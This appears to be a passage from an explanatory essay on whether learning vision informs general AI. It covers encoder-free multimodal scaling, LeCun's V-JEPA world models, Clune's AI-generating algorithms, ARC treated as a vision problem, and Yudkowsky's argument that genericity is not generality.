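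Across backbones from 0.6 to 6.4 billion weights, encoder-free models needed about three times as much computation to match those with an encoder. Brown and colleagues think Shukor and colleagues missed this because they averaged the errors on images with those on text and may have used too small a step size for the encoder. The result also casts doubt on the crossover that Chen and colleagues predict, since Brown's team trained models with up to 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP and the encoder-free ones were still behind.

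The two studies, however, measured different things and used different backbones. Each backbone in the crossover study consists of many small networks, and each token uses only a few of them. Without an encoder, the image patches concentrated on fewer of these networks, so training may have reserved some capacity for images without anyone planning it.

A threefold increase is far from prohibitive. The encoder also didn't need any knowledge of images from earlier training. Brown and colleagues found that spending 7% to 15% of the budget on pretraining it made little difference, and 60% made the model worse. Even when they didn't count the pretraining toward the budget, more of it improved the encoder's accuracy on ImageNet but not the finished model's answers. However, another vision model had written the captions for the training pictures, so some knowledge of images still came in through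 the data.

### Whether a general intelligence has to see well

Much of what people call intelligence evidently does not require strong vision. In January 2026, language models could already write working programs, although the best model got only half of BabyVision's children's puzzles right. People who have been blind from birth are better evidence, because they reason as well as anyone else. But they also have touch and hearing, and language models learn from text written mostly by people who can see.

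It is less clear whether training on images makes a model better at other things. Brown and colleagues continued training a model that had learned from a trillion tokens of text, once with images included and once with text alone. The two versions scored within a point of each other on text questions. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that images and text complement each other in training, and that vision needs much more data than language. Small models might gain little from images on text-only tests even if larger ones gain a lot.

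Brown and colleagues found that a model trained on text alone for the first quarter to three quarters of its training did clearly worse on questions about pictures than one trained without this delay, even though both saw the same total number of pictures. Training on language first therefore works, but it is probably not the best order for a system that has to see.

### Learning how the world behaves from video

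LeCun thinks text is the wrong place to start. In his talks, he compares the data used to train a language model with the data a four-year-old has received through the eyes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the two optic nerves together carry two million bytes per second, the child has received about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes. That is roughly the size of a large language model's training text, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read.

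The comparison is weaker than it sounds because video is repetitive, as recordings from children's head cameras showed, and because blind children learn how objects behave without this visual data. LeCun argues more convincingly that people rarely write down what everyone can see, such as the fact that a plate moves when somebody pulls the tablecloth under it.

LeCun's alternative is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, including the results of an action. It predicts codes rather than pixels, using the joint-embedding method he proposed for images. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which he and his colleagues released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained a second network on 62 hours of video of robot arms to predict how each movement would change the code.

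The robot receives a picture of the goal and plans by comparing possible movements. Suppose the code has two numbers and the goal's code is (3, 1). The network predicts that one movement will lead to (2, 0) and another to (0, 2). The differences from the goal add up to 1 + 1 = 2 for the first and 3 + 1 = 4 for the second, so the robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

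With this method, robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is good evidence that a network can learn something useful for acting from video. But the robots were still far less capable than a child, even though the network trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times what a four-year-old has seen. For longer tasks, people also had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps.

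LeCun's later work has made the training simpler. In November 2025, he and Randall Balestriero presented LeJEPA. Training of this kind usually needs several safeguards to stop the system from giving every picture the same code. LeJEPA replaces them with one penalty that spreads the codes out in a bell-curve shape. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build world models. Nobody has yet shown that a system trained this way can reason about subjects such as mathematics or law, where language models are strongest.

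Sitzmann proposes a related route in which a system learns the whole path from perception to action, without a 3D model that people chose. He has good evidence for this from generated video, but little so far from robots.

### Searching for the learner itself

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, draws a bolder conclusion from the history of vision. Learned features replaced hand-written ones such as SIFT, and Clune expects the same to happen to the parts of a learner that people still design. An algorithm that found all of them would be an AI-generating algorithm, and it would need to do three things:

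- **Find an architecture.** The algorithm tries many network designs and keeps those that learn best. When Clune wrote, designs found in this way had set records on both CIFAR and ImageNet.
- **Improve the learning procedure.** One method, MAML, searches for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. If one task needs a weight of 2 and another needs 4, a network that starts at 3 needs only a small change for either.
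- **Create the training tasks.** The algorithm invents environments for the learner and makes them harder as it improves.

Clune considers the last of these the hardest. Rewarding intelligence directly wouldn't work, because if a search started with bacteria and selected them by IQ test, they would all score the same. A score can also mislead. Rewarding engineers for devices that heated food ever faster wouldn't have led them to the microwave oven, which came out of radar technology.

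Clune's main evidence that this could work is that evolution has already done it. He says evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation" but gives no number (the 10^41 FLOP estimate discussed earlier is one attempt). He hopes researchers can keep what made evolution succeed while using far less computation.

Even a modest search takes a lot of computation, because it has to train many candidates. Training 1,000 networks the size of AlexNet would take about 4.7 × 10^20 FLOP, only a millionth of the computation in the largest training runs of 2025. Training 1,000 networks like DINOv3 would take about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a third of the computation in such a run. A search can therefore test small learners thoroughly but only a few of the size that people now use, and a design that works best at a small size may not be the best at a large one.

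So far, hand-designed models have done better than Clune expected. Most large vision and language models use the transformer, which people designed. But the approach he called manual hasn't gone as he described either. He thought researchers would have to discover dozens or hundreds of building blocks and then combine them in an effort like the Apollo program. Training one fairly simple design on far more data has achieved a lot without most of those blocks.

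Search now often starts from such models instead of from nothing. In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps an archive of the versions. Its score on a set of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%, although its language model stayed the same. This result supports the idea that search can improve parts that people used to design, but the search depended on a language model that people had already built.

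### Abstract puzzles as pictures

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests whether a program can work out a new rule from a few examples. Each task shows two to four pairs of coloured input and output grids. The rule might be to reflect a shape or let the coloured squares fall to the bottom. The program then gets two attempts to produce the output for a new input.

Most programs read the grids as text. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated them as images and trained a small vision transformer, with 18 million weights, on ARC data alone. For each new task, they trained it further on that task's examples, which took about 70 seconds. They also added assumptions from vision one at a time:

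| Version, with each change added to the one before | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Positions given as places in a single row | 26.8% |
| Positions given in two dimensions | 43.0% |
| Patches of 2 by 2 pixels in place of single pixels | 45.4% |
| Grids shifted at random during training | 48.3% |
| Grids enlarged at random during training | 54.5% |

Together, the visual assumptions doubled the score. Patches may help because a single square can have only ten colours, while a patch of four squares has 10,000 possible combinations, so the network can't rely on memorising a few symbols. How much each assumption adds depends on the order in which they are introduced. When Hu and colleagues went back to one-dimensional positions in the finished network, its score fell by only 3.5 points.

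A combination of several networks scored 60.4% on ARC, about the same as the average person's 60.2%. The best earlier network trained only on ARC data had scored 44.6%. These results are strong evidence that knowing how images behave helps with this kind of abstract reasoning when training data is scarce. On ARC-2, a harder set of tasks, the combination scored 11.1%.

General models have since done far better on the original tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has verified scores of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per task, and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It verifies scores on different tasks from those Hu and colleagues used, but that can't explain a gap of nearly 40 points. In ARC-AGI-3, the program has to work out the rules of small interactive games. The foundation reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with standard software,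 and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory.

The foundation normally gives models the ARC-1 grids as rows of numbers, so a system can evidently solve such puzzles without seeing them as pictures. The system may still have learned about reflection and falling objects from other data, including images. This resembles the result for photographs, where building in rotations helped most when the network had little else to learn from.

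### From one sense to a whole mind

According to Yudkowsky, about half of the neocortex of nonhuman primates handles only vision. Most experts also expected general learning methods to fail at vision. If gradient descent can produce such complicated visual processing without anyone understanding it, complexity alone is no reason to think that the rest of intelligence needs a designer. The transformer had also learned to translate text before anyone applied it to photographs. Anyone who thinks that planning or reasoning must be different now has to explain why.

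One plausible reason that vision is easier to learn than a task like running a company is feedback. In masked prediction, a model predicts hidden parts of a photograph, and the photograph itself provides the correct answers. Someone running a company may wait ten years to find out whether a strategy worked, and still not know which decision was responsible. Gradient descent depends on small, measurable improvements, and there may be hardly any in a task like this.

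Yudkowsky objects that intelligence depends on many specialised parts working together, and that a method people can train on almost anything isn't a mind. He writes that "genericity is not the same as generality." His example is an eye that needs five genes. If each gene occurred independently in a fifth of the population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. With 50 such genes, only about one in 10^35 would. Evolution avoided this problem by adding parts to something that already worked. A learner would need a similar path, on which each new ability is useful before the others exist.

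Language models have learned a good deal of reasoning gradually, because each slightly better guess at the next word lowers the error. Writing computer programs and many mathematical proofs is also easy to practise, since a machine can check the results. The inference from vision seems sound for abilities like these. It is much weaker for abilities that take years to show results, because nobody can give a learner millions of attempts at them.
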